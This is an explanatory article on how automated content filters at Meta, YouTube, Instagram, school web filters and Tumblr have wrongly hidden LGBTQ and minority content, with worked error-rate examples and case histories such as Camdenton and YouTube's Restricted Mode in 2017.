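# Automated content filters that suppressed LGBTQ and minority expression

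## How automated filters decide, and how a group can be burdened

In January 2025 Meta's software flagged one image of an eight-image poem on Instagram, a call to protest against Argentina's government, because it suspected... 

a breach of the company's rule on slurs. A moderator who could see only that image removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the author's appeal, as the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* recounts.

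The software was an automated content filter, a program that scores or labels content and triggers an action such as hiding, removing or demoting it. Schools, social networks and video sites use filters to keep sexual material, abuse and hate away from people who are too young for it or do not want it. Users, researchers and sometimes the companies have documented filters that hid or penalised lawful speech by LGBTQ people, Black people and other minorities, who are often among the people the filters are meant to protect. In the poem's case, Meta restored the image only after the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram, took up the case. The Board found that the post broke no rule.

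Platforms in the European Union must file a record of each moderation decision. In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained about 3.8 billion records from the previous 180 days. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. The records cover decisions about product listings as well as speech.

### From a written rule to a removed post

A filter starts from a written rule, such as Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which bans content that attacks people with slurs but allows posts that condemn a slur or use it in an empowering way. The second exception covers reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense.

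To turn a rule into software, a company usually has people, called annotators, label examples as breaking the rule or keeping it. A classifier is a model trained on these examples to sort new content into categories. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a classifier at Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Training can continue after launch. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes classifiers that learn from each decision the company's reviewers make.

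The classifier gives each new post a score, often between 0 and 1, and a separate system compares the score with a threshold. If the poem's image scored 0.8, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would act on it, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would not. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems and added layers of review, which cut mistakes in the US by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). A higher threshold also tends to let more harmful posts through.

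Newer systems can work more directly from written rules. A guard model, for example, is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to more advanced AI enforcement, in which people still write the rules. Meta tests the new systems against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, so the standard includes any blind spots those reviewers have.

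Once a post crosses the threshold, the filter may remove it, demote it in feeds, withhold advertising money from its author or hide it from some viewers. YouTube's Restricted Mode hides videos from some viewers, and Johanna Wright of YouTube conceded in *Restricted Mode* (2017) that it had wrongly hidden some LGBTQ videos. The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Council of the European Union approved in 2022, requires platforms to tell users why they restricted visibility or payment, and disclose any use of automation in the decision.

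What a website does with a classifier's scores affects whom a bad score harms. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives high scores to comments containing the word "gay", whether or not they are toxic. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, users will find it hard to discuss gay people. If it uses the scores to decide which comments moderators read first, it may publish comments containing "gay" before others, though this may harm no one if moderators release comments in batches.

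Human review of flagged posts protects them less than it may seem to, because a post that passes can be sent for review again. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerns a US couple, both transgender and non-binary, who posted bare-chested photographs while raising money for one partner's chest surgery. Moderators cleared the first post after three user reports, but another moderator removed it after a fourth. If each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongful removal, the chance over four reviews is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Accounts that attract hostile reports therefore face a higher risk of wrongful removal, even when reviews are equally accurate for everyone.

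The author can then appeal. EU law gives users at least six months to complain for free and bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone. Users may also go to an outside dispute body, though it cannot impose a binding settlement. Human review on appeal corrects little if the second reviewer works from the same material as the first, as happened with the poem.

### Two kinds of error

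A false positive is acceptable content that the filter wrongly flags. A false negative is harmful content that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the filter wrongly flags:

false positive rate = acceptable posts flagged ÷ all acceptable posts

The false positive rate measures how likely a post that follows the rules is to be removed anyway, and it can be compared between groups. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 11,000 posts, 9,900 from group A and 1,100 from group B, and one in eleven of each group's posts is harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful posts in each group, but it also flags 2% of A's acceptable posts and 10% of B's.

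| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Harmful posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts missed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All posts judged correctly | 97.3% | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| Flagged posts that were harmful | 82% | 47% | 76% |

The company can truthfully report that its filter classifies more than 96% of posts correctly. Yet group B loses acceptable posts at five times group A's rate, and more than half of the group B posts that the filter flags are acceptable. Group B writes only a tenth of all posts, so its losses have little effect on overall accuracy.

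Dixon and colleagues built a summary measure for comparisons like this one. They used identity terms, words that name a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". For each term *t*, they calculated the false positive rate among test phrases containing it, then added up how far these rates were from the overall rate: Σ|FPR − FPRₜ|. A total of zero means the rate is the same for every term. The result holds only for the chosen threshold, since moving it changes all the rates.

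Meta publishes a different figure, precision, which is the share of removed posts that broke a rule (the table's bottom row, if the filter removes everything it flags). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision alone isn't enough to calculate a false positive rate, because it leaves out the acceptable posts that stayed up.

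According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted that quarter. If most posts are acceptable, the overall false positive rate was at most roughly 0.1%. The rate for a small group could still be much higher. A group that writes 1% of all posts could lose 2% of its acceptable ones, twenty times that limit, and add only about 0.02 percentage points to the share of all posts wrongly removed.

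### Four sources of burden

Sometimes the rule itself covers the group's speech. When the Oversight Board considered the couple's photographs, Meta's nudity policy banned uncovered female nipples, with exceptions that included breastfeeding, protest and surgery. The Board criticised the policy for assuming a binary view of gender and found that it created greater barriers for women, trans and non-binary people. A filter that enforced such a rule perfectly would still burden these groups, but it would have no false positives, so error rates would not show the burden. A more accurate classifier would only find more of the forbidden images.

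Only changing the rule would relieve the burden, and the case for changing it depends on values. Meta defended its restrictions by saying that some users are sensitive to nudity and that sexual images might be shared without consent. The couple's posts are a less clear example of the nudity rule's effects, because tape or hands covered their nipples and Meta said that even uncovered ones would have been allowed in that context. Moderators had removed the posts under a separate rule on sexual solicitation, and Meta called both removals errors, so the Board's criticism of the nudity rule can't rest on them.

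Skewed training examples can also cause errors, even if every label is correct. In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of comments in the general test sample were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The data had too few harmless comments about gay people, and early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Adding harmless comments that contain the word can reduce the error.

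Annotators may also misread the speech they label. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans and some other people, and an annotator who does not know it could mark a friendly remark as rude. Fluent speakers can also misjudge a post. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), an account about queer Arab culture had listed insults for effeminate men to reclaim them. The post reached Meta's moderators because users reported it, not because a filter flagged it. All of the moderators were fluent in Arabic, but three of the five reviews ruled against the post.

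If a company trains a classifier on decisions like those, the classifier can learn the same mistakes. They are also hard for the company to spot, because a classifier that repeats a misreading will look accurate when the people who label the test examples share it.

Some context never reaches the filter. The force of a slur depends on who uses it, to whom and what else they are saying, and a classifier that receives a single image has little of this information. In the poem's case, the moderator also had only one image. The Oversight Board thought it "virtually impossible" to recognise the permitted use without the other seven images, which better training labels would not have supplied. The Board also faulted guidance that kept reviewers from using context to work out intent.

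A similar removal came before the Oversight Board in April 2026. *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* concerns a Brazilian series of images about older lesbian couples. Meta had removed an image that contained no slur, though the reclaimed word appeared in two of the others. The decision leaves open whether software or a person first flagged the post, so it is evidence about Meta's enforcement but may not be evidence about its filters.

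### What would establish suppression

Filters wrongly remove some posts from everyone, so a study needs a comparison group to show that a filter suppresses a particular group. Dixon and colleagues created an artificial comparison by inserting identity terms into fixed sentence patterns, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", to produce 77,000 test examples, half of them toxic. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a difference in score points to the term. The method also works without knowing who wrote a comment, information that platforms and researchers often lack. But it cannot measure how often real people lose posts, because the sentences are invented.

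To measure that, the study needs to know how many acceptable posts each group published. Complaints do not provide that number. The Board received 130 public comments on the couple's case, many from trans and non-binary people and women who described similar mistakes. The comments are good reason to think the problem recurs, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate, because people whose posts stayed up had little reason to write in.

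Someone independent must also judge what the filter should have flagged. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) shows why, using machine-written texts scored by Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the texts that scored above 0.5, against 0.7% of all texts. That gap could come from a biased classifier, or from texts that really were abusive about gay people. As a rough check, one author read 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. One person's reading of 50 texts is weak evidence, and because about a third were unclear, another reader might have reached a quite different false-positive rate.

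According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers relabel samples of removed content, sometimes in pairs with a third person to break ties. But they apply Meta's own rules, and the published precision estimate is not broken down by group. In 2022 the Oversight Board objected to this kind of average, arguing that Meta must also consider how its hate-speech enforcement affects particular marginalised groups. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but that provision does not require a breakdown by group either.

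In September 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish its accuracy audits in a form that allows comparison between languages or regions. Meta first offered to share global data with the Board in confidence, then postponed the assessment while it changed its enforcement methods. In April 2026 the Board was still waiting for the data.

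## Filters for schools and young people, and YouTube Restricted Mode

American schools mostly filter the web by category. Filtering companies sort websites under labels such as "games", "news" or "porn", and each school district chooses which labels to block. A pupil who tries to open a blocked site sees a notice instead. Districts often choose without knowing everything a label covers, because the companies treat that information as proprietary, according to The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024).

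Schools use these filters largely to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law passed in 2000. A school that wants subsidised internet access must keep pupils from seeing images that are obscene or harmful to minors. The requirement does not cover text. A district can lose its subsidy for filtering too little, but the Act sets no penalty for filtering too much.

### The Camdenton case

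Camdenton R-III, a school district in Missouri, used a free product called URL Blacklist to block four categories of websites: advertisements, pornography, "mixed adult" and "sexuality". In 2011 PFLAG, a support organisation for LGBT people and their families, sued the district along with three other website publishers and a student using the name Jane Doe. Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri traced in her *Order* (2012) how support groups were put in the same category as pornography.

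URL Blacklist took addresses from DMOZ, a directory that volunteers had compiled to help people find good websites. DMOZ kept "sexuality" apart from "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", which had its own divisions for history, law, politics and religion. URL Blacklist merged the two sections, putting more than 99% of the sites from each into its own "sexuality" category. Websites hostile to LGBT people generally went under "religion", which Camdenton did not block, but Evangelicals Concerned, a religious site that supported gay people, went under "sexuality". PFLAG identified 41 supportive websites that the category blocked, then tested them on five other school filters. None of those filters blocked any of the sites as material the Act prohibits.

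The category was also poor at identifying pornography. David Hinkle, who developed a rival product called CIPAFilter, found that only 2.4% of the sites in the "sexuality" category contained material that his own filter classed as prohibited. In a sample of 500 sexually explicit sites, URL Blacklist missed about 150 (30%), while CIPAFilter missed 16 (3.2%). Hinkle had a commercial interest in these results, and the first one takes his product's labels as the standard. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Camdenton could have blocked more pornography and fewer support groups by changing products.

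The district answered that pupils could ask for any site to be unblocked. Over five or six years it had received about 2,000 requests and granted some 80% of them, usually within a day. The court did not think this solved the problem. The request form asked for a username based on the pupil's real name, and Jane Doe feared that using it would invite more taunting. Only pupils looking for one side of the debate had to ask. The district also knew what the category did, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had written to it twice. It unblocked only the four websites that the letters named.

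On 14 February 2012 the Camdenton district told the court that URL Blacklist had traced the misfiling to a "script error". URL Blacklist's correction fixed some of the sites but not all. The next day the judge found that PFLAG was likely to win its claim of viewpoint discrimination under the First Amendment. She gave the district 30 days to stop using the system as configured and barred any replacement that discriminated against supportive sites. The order was preliminary, so its findings would not have bound a later trial, but the parties settled. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Consent Judgment* (2012) required the district to unblock the websites listed in the complaint, monitor the category for new mistakes, provide quarterly lists of blocked sites for 18 months and pay $125,000 in costs and legal fees.

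The ruling is fairly narrow. Camdenton had relied on a 2003 Supreme Court decision that let public libraries filter out pornography. The judge replied that those libraries had excluded a subject, while Camdenton had excluded one opinion about a subject. If the district had blocked everything on LGBT issues, both supportive and hostile, she would have applied the more lenient test from the library case. A filter that blocked both sides could therefore be easier to defend in court, even though it would hide more from pupils.

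### School filters since Camdenton

The Rockwood district, about 150 miles from Camdenton, blocks a similar category. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that Rockwood's filter, ContentKeeper, puts LGBTQ support groups, information and entertainment news under "human sexuality". Younger pupils cannot open The Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for LGBTQ young people, or It Gets Better, which encourages them, but they can open Focus on the Family, a fundamentalist Christian group whose material The Markup describes as anti-LGBTQ. Rockwood opened some of the supportive sites to high-school pupils after individual requests. Its chief information officer, Bob Deneau, said he had not known about the Camdenton case.

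In Katy, Texas, a student, Cameron Samuels, challenged the same ContentKeeper category with the ACLU's help, and the school board unblocked it for high schools. The board later refused a parent's request to unblock The Trevor Project in elementary schools. These disputes are harder than Camdenton's because a district may reasonably want stricter settings for a seven-year-old than for a seventeen-year-old. But age does not explain why Rockwood's younger pupils can read only one side.

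It is unclear how common such blocking is. The Markup requested records from 26 school districts for *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) and received some from 16. Thirteen of those supplied category labels, and only Rockwood had a specific category for LGBTQ websites. Its records listed almost 50 sites under that label, none of which had pornographic images. The Markup chose 15 of the 26 districts because they led the country in banning library books, so the sample probably leans towards restrictive districts. But ten districts, including Katy, refused to hand over records, which may have shown more blocking.

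The records also contain 1.9 billion blocks in a single month. That total includes advertisements and other page elements whose absence nobody would notice, and the logs do not record whether a pupil, a teacher or a visitor requested the page. Games and social media were among the most frequently blocked categories. The case for a problem with LGBTQ sites depends on which sites the filters block, not on the total number of blocks.

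The ACLU had asked filter companies in 2011 to drop their LGBTQ categories, and two of them, Lightspeed and iboss, did. Securly, which more than 20,000 schools use, kept a "sexual content" category that covers sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy but excludes pornography. The company told The Markup that the category helps schools avoid blocking too much, because they can allow these sites for suitable age groups. Seattle supports this argument, since it uses Securly and leaves the category open. But a district can also use the category to block every LGBTQ advocacy site at once, and pupils have few ways to object. Only three of the 16 districts let them ask directly for a site to be unblocked.

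CalMatters (2025) reported that about 70% of both teachers and students said web filters got in the way of assignments. The figure covers all schoolwork, so it shows that overblocking is widespread but not whether filters block LGBTQ pages more often than others.

### What Restricted Mode is for

Many of the districts in The Markup's records blocked YouTube. YouTube had introduced Restricted Mode in 2010, partly to make schools and libraries comfortable with offering access to the site. The setting blocks videos that YouTube's systems classify as too mature and hides all comments.

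Restricted Mode is off by default. Individuals can switch it on for themselves, parents can do so for a child, and administrators can do so for all the computers in a school or library. In 2017 Wright, then a YouTube vice president, said it accounted for about 1.5% of daily views. That is a small share, but it may include many of the young people who have nowhere else to watch. Some people answered complaints about hidden videos by saying that anyone who disliked the setting could turn it off, but Gender Analysis (2017), a video series about transgender issues, pointed out that pupils on a school computer may not be able to.

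School web filters typically label whole sites, while Restricted Mode filters individual videos. YouTube disclosed little about how it selected them. In 2017 it mentioned "community flagging, age-restrictions, and other signals" (TechCrunch, 2017). Its help page now says that an automated system mainly checks signals such as a video's title, the language used in it, and its metadata (the description and other attached information). It also says that a viewer's report does not hide a video automatically but sends it to human reviewers, who may restrict it to adults, which also removes it from Restricted Mode.

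### March and April 2017

Complaints about Restricted Mode began to spread on 16 March 2017. Rowan Ellis, a British video maker with about 22,600 subscribers, posted a video titled "YouTube is Anti-LGBT?" and said the setting had hidden about 40 of her videos. She argued that even if the fault was accidental, it would make it harder for young LGBTQ people to find support, and that people should ask why software had come to treat such videos as inappropriate.

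Another creator, NeonFiona, compared her channel with the setting on and off. With it on, videos with "gay", "lesbian" or "bisexual" in the title disappeared, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube's Restricted Mode Is Hiding Some LGBT Content*. NeonFiona contrasted them with "An Honest Chat About Being Single", which discussed sex, while the videos about bisexuality did not. This is the closest the episode comes to a controlled comparison, because the videos share a presenter and an audience. It suggests that the words in the titles mattered more than the sexual content, but it comes from a single channel, and the videos will have differed in other ways too.

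SeaineLove, a transgender creator, reported that Restricted Mode had hidden three recent videos about being trans, including one called "I Am Transgender" in which the swearing was censored. The Fader's *YouTube Has Issued A Statement Following Complaints Over Hidden LGBTQ Videos* (2017) describes how Tyler Oakley, who had more than 8 million subscribers, complained on 19 March that the mode was hiding his video "8 Black LGBTQ+ Trailblazers Who Inspire Me". Other hidden videos included a lesbian couple reading their wedding vows and make-up tutorials by trans people.

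A few creators counted how many of their videos Restricted Mode hid. It hid 151 of 216 advice videos (70%) on the channel Everyone Is Gay, which answered questions sent in by young people, according to Autostraddle's *YouTube Restricts LGBTQ Content to Protect Children*. It also hid 10 of the 20 episodes of *First Person*, a series made with PBS Digital. There was no obvious logic to which episodes it hid, since one on non-binary identities remained visible while one on growing up intersex did not. Gender Analysis could find only 7 of its 26 videos, and the missing 73% included rebuttals of false claims about transition.

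These counts are better evidence than single examples because each gives a total as well as the number hidden. But they don't include a comparison, such as the figure for an advice channel that spoke just as frankly to straight teenagers. Creators with many hidden videos also had more reason to publish their numbers. Gizmodo noted that Restricted Mode had also hidden videos by gamers and by an ASMR channel, which makes quiet sounds for relaxation, while leaving many LGBTQ videos visible.

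YouTube's first public response, on 19 March, treated the setting as working more or less as designed. The company wrote on Twitter that LGBTQ videos were available in Restricted Mode, "but videos that discuss more sensitive issues may not be." It regretted "any confusion". A spokesperson said these issues included "health, politics and sexuality" (Griffin, 2017, *YouTube admits that LGBT videos are hidden in its 'restricted mode'*).

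Many critics thought the explanation made matters worse. "Sexuality" can mean sexual activity or sexual orientation, so a rule against discussing it could cover almost any coming-out story. The Autostraddle writer, who had helped make the Everyone Is Gay videos, objected that politicians and religious leaders used words like "inappropriate" and "mature" to present LGBTQ people as a danger to children.

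By the evening of 20 March YouTube had changed its position. Wright wrote that the feature "isn't working the way it should", apologised and promised a fix. Wright blamed the mistakes on the system's trouble with context and nuance. The post named four wrongly hidden videos: "Her Vows" by Ash Hardell, "Coming Out To Grandma" by Calum McSwiggan, a music video by Tegan and Sara, and a comedy sketch about a woman interrupted during a BBC interview. The sketch had no LGBTQ theme, which supports the view that the fault was broad. YouTube's staff restored the four videos by hand and planned to use creators' feedback to train the system.

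The larger correction came on 21 April (Gajanan, 2017, *YouTube Changes Restricted Mode After Backlash for Blocking LGBTQ Videos*). YouTube's engineers had fixed "an issue that was incorrectly filtering videos", and 12 million more videos were available in Restricted Mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. YouTube's *An update on Restricted Mode* also stated that the setting should not filter out videos because of a person's gender identity, sexual orientation, race, religion or political views. The company opened a form for reporting wrongly hidden videos and published the rules the setting was meant to follow.

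Some creators saw no improvement, and a few later took YouTube to court. A video maker writing in Out days after the announcement found that the same videos were still missing. They covered gay veterans, discrimination against trans people, LGBTQ figures in entertainment, the science of HIV and the ethics of outing. Newer videos were missing too, including one about the Supreme Court judge Neil Gorsuch and one about a drag convention, which disappeared before the creator had published it.

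The drag video may have been missing from Restricted Mode only because the system had not yet reviewed it, which YouTube says can happen with new uploads. Such a delay cannot explain why the older videos were missing. Either the fix had not reached them, or YouTube's systems were excluding them under the rules.

### What the 12 million can show

If "hundreds of thousands" means anything from 200,000 to 900,000, LGBTQ videos made up between 1.7% and 7.5% of the 12 million restored videos. It isn't possible to tell from that share alone whether the fault was biased against LGBTQ people.

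The question is whether an acceptable LGBTQ video was more likely to disappear than any other acceptable video, which means comparing two false positive rates. Let *s* be the LGBTQ share of the wrongly hidden videos and *p* the LGBTQ share of all the videos that belonged in Restricted Mode. The total number of eligible videos cancels out, which leaves:

LGBTQ false positive rate ÷ rate for other videos = [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

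YouTube's announcement gives a range for *s* but no figure for *p*. The answer depends heavily on *p*, as some invented values show.

| If LGBTQ videos were this share of all eligible videos | Ratio if 200,000 were restored | Ratio if 900,000 were restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 3% | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the fault hid LGBTQ videos and other videos at the same rate. If LGBTQ videos made up 1% of all videos, they were between 1.7 and 8 times as likely as others to be hidden, but if they made up 10%, they were less likely. YouTube also did not define "featuring LGBTQ+ content", and a looser definition would raise both *s* and *p*.

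Another version of the announcement, on YouTube's blog for British creators, puts the total at "hundreds of thousands" of videos of all types, including 300,000 with LGBTQ content. If the total was below a million, LGBTQ videos were more than 30% of it, far above any plausible share of YouTube as a whole, and the fault would clearly have hit them hardest. But that total conflicts with the 12 million figure, which YouTube repeated two months later, and the text reads like an earlier draft. If 300,000 of the 12 million videos had LGBTQ content, their share was 2.5%, which is within the uncertain range.

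The absolute number is much more certain. By YouTube's account, its software had wrongly hidden at least a couple of hundred thousand LGBTQ videos from the schools, libraries and families that used the setting. That was a real loss to those viewers, even if the software hid videos on other subjects at the same rate. The 12 million figure counts only the videos that engineers restored, so it leaves out those still hidden by mistake and those YouTube meant to exclude.

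### The fault and the rules

Fixing the engineering fault could not restore videos that the rules excluded. The April 2017 rules barred "overly detailed conversations about sex", although some straightforward sex education might stay available. YouTube called sex one of the harder topics to train its systems on. Another rule, on "mature subjects", excluded videos that gave specific details about terrorism, war, crime and political conflicts that had led to death or serious injury, even if the videos showed nothing graphic.

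These rules may affect some groups more than others, even though they mention none. A frank video about safer sex between men could be too detailed under the first rule, and a careful report on killings of gay men could fall under the second. Straight creators face the same limits, but a teenager who gets no such information at school or at home loses more when the video is filtered out.

In June 2017 YouTube conceded that its policies had been part of the problem. *A Message on Pride and LGBTQ Initiatives* lists "kissing at weddings, personal accounts of difficult events, and speaking out against discrimination" among the material that Restricted Mode should have let through. After consulting LGBTQ creators and dozens of LGBTQ employees, YouTube rewrote its guidelines to allow such material. Under the new guidelines, people could describe discrimination or violence they had suffered because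 they belonged to a protected group, as long as they avoided graphic language and images. The company also promised that staff would review every video submitted through the complaint form.

The explanations YouTube gave in March and April were incomplete. Restricted Mode had hidden some videos because of a technical fault, and others because YouTube's rules, or its interpretation of the rules, did not clearly allow them. The company never published how many videos each problem affected.

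In *Restricted modes*, Southerton, Marshall and colleagues argue that content classification systems and platforms' replies to their critics both act as "norm-producing technologies". The June guidelines give this argument some support. Someone has to judge which parts of LGBTQ life suit young viewers before deciding that a school-friendly YouTube should include a wedding kiss but not a detailed talk about sex. LGBTQ people took part in that judgement through the consultation, but it was still not a technical decision.

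The current rules are similar, with clearer wording on affection. YouTube says some straightforward content about "sexual education, affection, or identity" may appear in Restricted Mode, as may kissing that is not overly sexualised or the focal point of the video. Because the rules say only that this content "may" appear, the system can still hide it. The guidance on identity is also under the heading "Sexual situations", a smaller-scale version of the overlap in Camdenton's filter. YouTube acknowledges that applying these rules without context could exclude important content. It promises to work on including personal stories, but only those that follow the same rules.

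A creator can check whether Restricted Mode hides a video by turning the setting on and searching for the video. If it is missing, the creator can send feedback or edit the video. Editing may prompt another automated review.

Even with better rules, the incentive to hide too much would remain. Gender Analysis speculated in 2017 that on a site as large as YouTube, a 1% failure rate could leave hundreds of unsuitable videos in the results for almost any search. A company will get complaints from parents who find one of these videos, but not from teenagers who never learn that a coming-out video exists. It is therefore likely to choose a low threshold for hiding videos and accept the false positives.

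### Instagram's hidden hashtags

Instagram's filter for teenagers made a cruder mistake by blocking searches for LGBTQ hashtags, the labels that users attach to posts so that others can find them. This cut off a main route to the posts. User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* reported in January 2025 that, for months, teenagers who searched for #gay, #lesbian, #bisexual, #trans, #nonbinary or dozens of similar hashtags had seen a blank page. A notice directed them to Instagram's restrictions on sensitive content, which explain why the app hides sexually explicit posts.

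Meta lifted the restrictions after User Mag asked about them. A spokesperson said that the company had "mistakenly restricted" the terms and did not consider LGBTQ words sensitive, which confirms that the block was real and broke Meta's own policy. Unlike with YouTube's 12 million, it is clear whom this block burdened even without knowing what share of Instagram posts are LGBTQ, because a block on the words "gay" and "lesbian" falls on LGBTQ posts almost by definition.

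Meta said it was still trying to determine when the error began. User Mag's article doesn't say how many teenagers or searches were affected, and it gives no measurements to support its claim that posts about straight couples flourished at the same time. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, asked Meta to explain how the error had happened and argued that the company should test significant changes before launch. A basic test, searching for the most common identity terms from a teenager's account, could have caught this error.

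Instagram applied its sensitive content filter to teenagers by default, whereas a YouTube viewer, a parent or a school has to switch Restricted Mode on. In September 2024 Meta began moving users under 18 into Teen Accounts, and those under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Many of the teenagers who lost these search results had therefore never chosen a filter, and several told User Mag that they did not know the setting existed.

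### Filtering by estimated age in 2026

Default filters now reach more people because platforms no longer rely on the birthday a user types in. Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox are trying harder to identify children's accounts as public opinion and regulators turn against them, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

Meta places everyone it believes to be under 18 in a "13+" content setting, and looks for teenagers who have listed an adult birthday. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes an expansion of this search on Instagram in the EU and Brazil and on Facebook in the US. To find children under 13, who are not allowed accounts, Meta's software also scans profiles for mentions of school years or birthday parties. In some countries it also looks for visual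 clues such as height and bone structure. If a content filter makes a mistake like the one with the hashtags, it will now affect teenagers who would once have avoided it by giving a false age, as well as adults the software misclassifies as teenagers.

YouTube began estimating the ages of some American users in 2025 with a machine-learning model. By 2026 it was also using the model in countries including Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and members of the European Economic Area. Biometric Update's *Google rolls out age inference in Canada* describes a further launch. The model uses signals such as a person's searches and the categories of video they have watched, and its estimate overrides the birthday on the account. If it wrongly judges someone to be under 18, they can appeal with a government ID or a selfie. In the US, a petition against the system gathered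 100,000 signatures.

Users the model estimates to be under 18 cannot play age-restricted videos. They also see non-personalised advertising, reminders to take a break and fewer recommendations of videos that could cause problems if watched repeatedly, according to Android Authority.

YouTube's Restricted Mode hides all age-restricted videos and many that have no age restriction. A 15-year-old may therefore be able to watch a coming-out story at home but not on a school computer with Restricted Mode turned on. Parents can also use Google's Family Link app to lock Restricted Mode on some children's accounts so that the child cannot turn it off.

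No one has yet measured whether age estimation burdens LGBTQ users in particular. *What YouTube's AI "Age Estimator" Gets Wrong*, by the anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P., raises the case of LGBTQ teenagers searching for community. The concern is reasonable because the model uses these searches to estimate age, and a teenager who is not out may avoid them. To measure any such effect, a researcher would need to know how often the model misjudges LGBTQ adults compared with other adults, and how often reviewers put age restrictions on acceptable LGBTQ videos.

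Recommendations are even harder to check. In January 2026 YouTube published principles that define higher- and lower-quality videos for teenagers, and it uses them to show some videos more often, such as those from Khan Academy and TED-Ed. According to MAM's *YouTube představil nové možnosti podpory pro dospívající a rodiny* (2026), YouTube developed the principles with its youth advisory committee and a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. As MAM describes them, the principles do not single out LGBTQ videos. In 2017, creators could discover a problem by turning on Restricted Mode and seeing which videos disappeared. But a video that YouTube recommends less often to teenagers stays on its channel, and its creator may notice only that fewer young people are watching.

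## Tumblr's adult-content ban and automated nudity detection

In December 2018, Tumblr, a blogging site popular with LGBTQ young people, banned most nudity and sexual imagery and used software to detect it across the whole service. Such software analyzes the images themselves, whereas school filters mostly classify whole websites and YouTube's Restricted Mode relies mainly on titles and other text. The ban removed material that many LGBTQ users valued, and the software also flagged posts that the ban allowed.

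### How software detects nudity

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each point. An image classifier is usually a neural network, a program that passes these numbers through many layers of simple calculations. In a trained network, the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger patterns such as limbs or faces. The last layer scores how likely the picture is to be explicit.

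Developers train the network by feeding it labelled pictures and adjusting its calculations when its scores differ from the labels. According to a Wired report quoted by Best Practice AI, the training sets typically contain millions of examples of "porn and not-porn". The network learns whatever patterns separate the two groups of pictures, without being given a definition of nudity, so its mistakes depend on what those groups contained.

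Pornographic pictures contain a lot of bare skin, so large, smooth areas in skin colours tend to raise the network's score. A photograph of a baby in a bath has such areas too, and so do some pictures of pottery or raw meat. If nearly all the training pictures were photographs, a line drawing lacks the colours and textures that the network normally uses, and its score may depend on little more than a few curves.

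Unusual bodies are hard to classify for two reasons. The training set may contain few examples of them, such as chests after gender-affirming surgery. Also, if the rule treats women's nipples as explicit but not men's, annotators have to sort chests by sex before labeling them. The network learns to reproduce their guesses, and its scores may be erratic for people whose bodies fit neither group.

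As with the Argentine protest poem, whether an image breaks the rules may also depend on its context. The same photograph of a bare chest may break a rule in one post and fall under an exception for protest or medical information in another.

Even an accurate classifier will wrongly flag many pictures on a large site, because most pictures are harmless. Suppose 10,000 of a million pictures are explicit. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will flag 9,500 explicit pictures and 9,900 harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of all pictures correctly, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. A collection of absurd mistakes is therefore weak evidence about a classifier's overall accuracy.

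### Tumblr before the ban

Tumblr used to allow pornography. Bloggers who posted occasional nudity could mark their blogs "NSFW" (not safe for work), and those who posted a lot could mark them "adult", which made the blogs harder for younger users to reach. *Tumblr to Ban 'Adult Content.' Some Users Aren't Happy* (Stampler, 2018) cites research from 2016, when the site had 130 million users. Fewer than 1% of them posted pornography and about 22% viewed it, but 28%, or about 36 million people, came across it unintentionally. Tumblr therefore had good reason to give users more control over what they saw.

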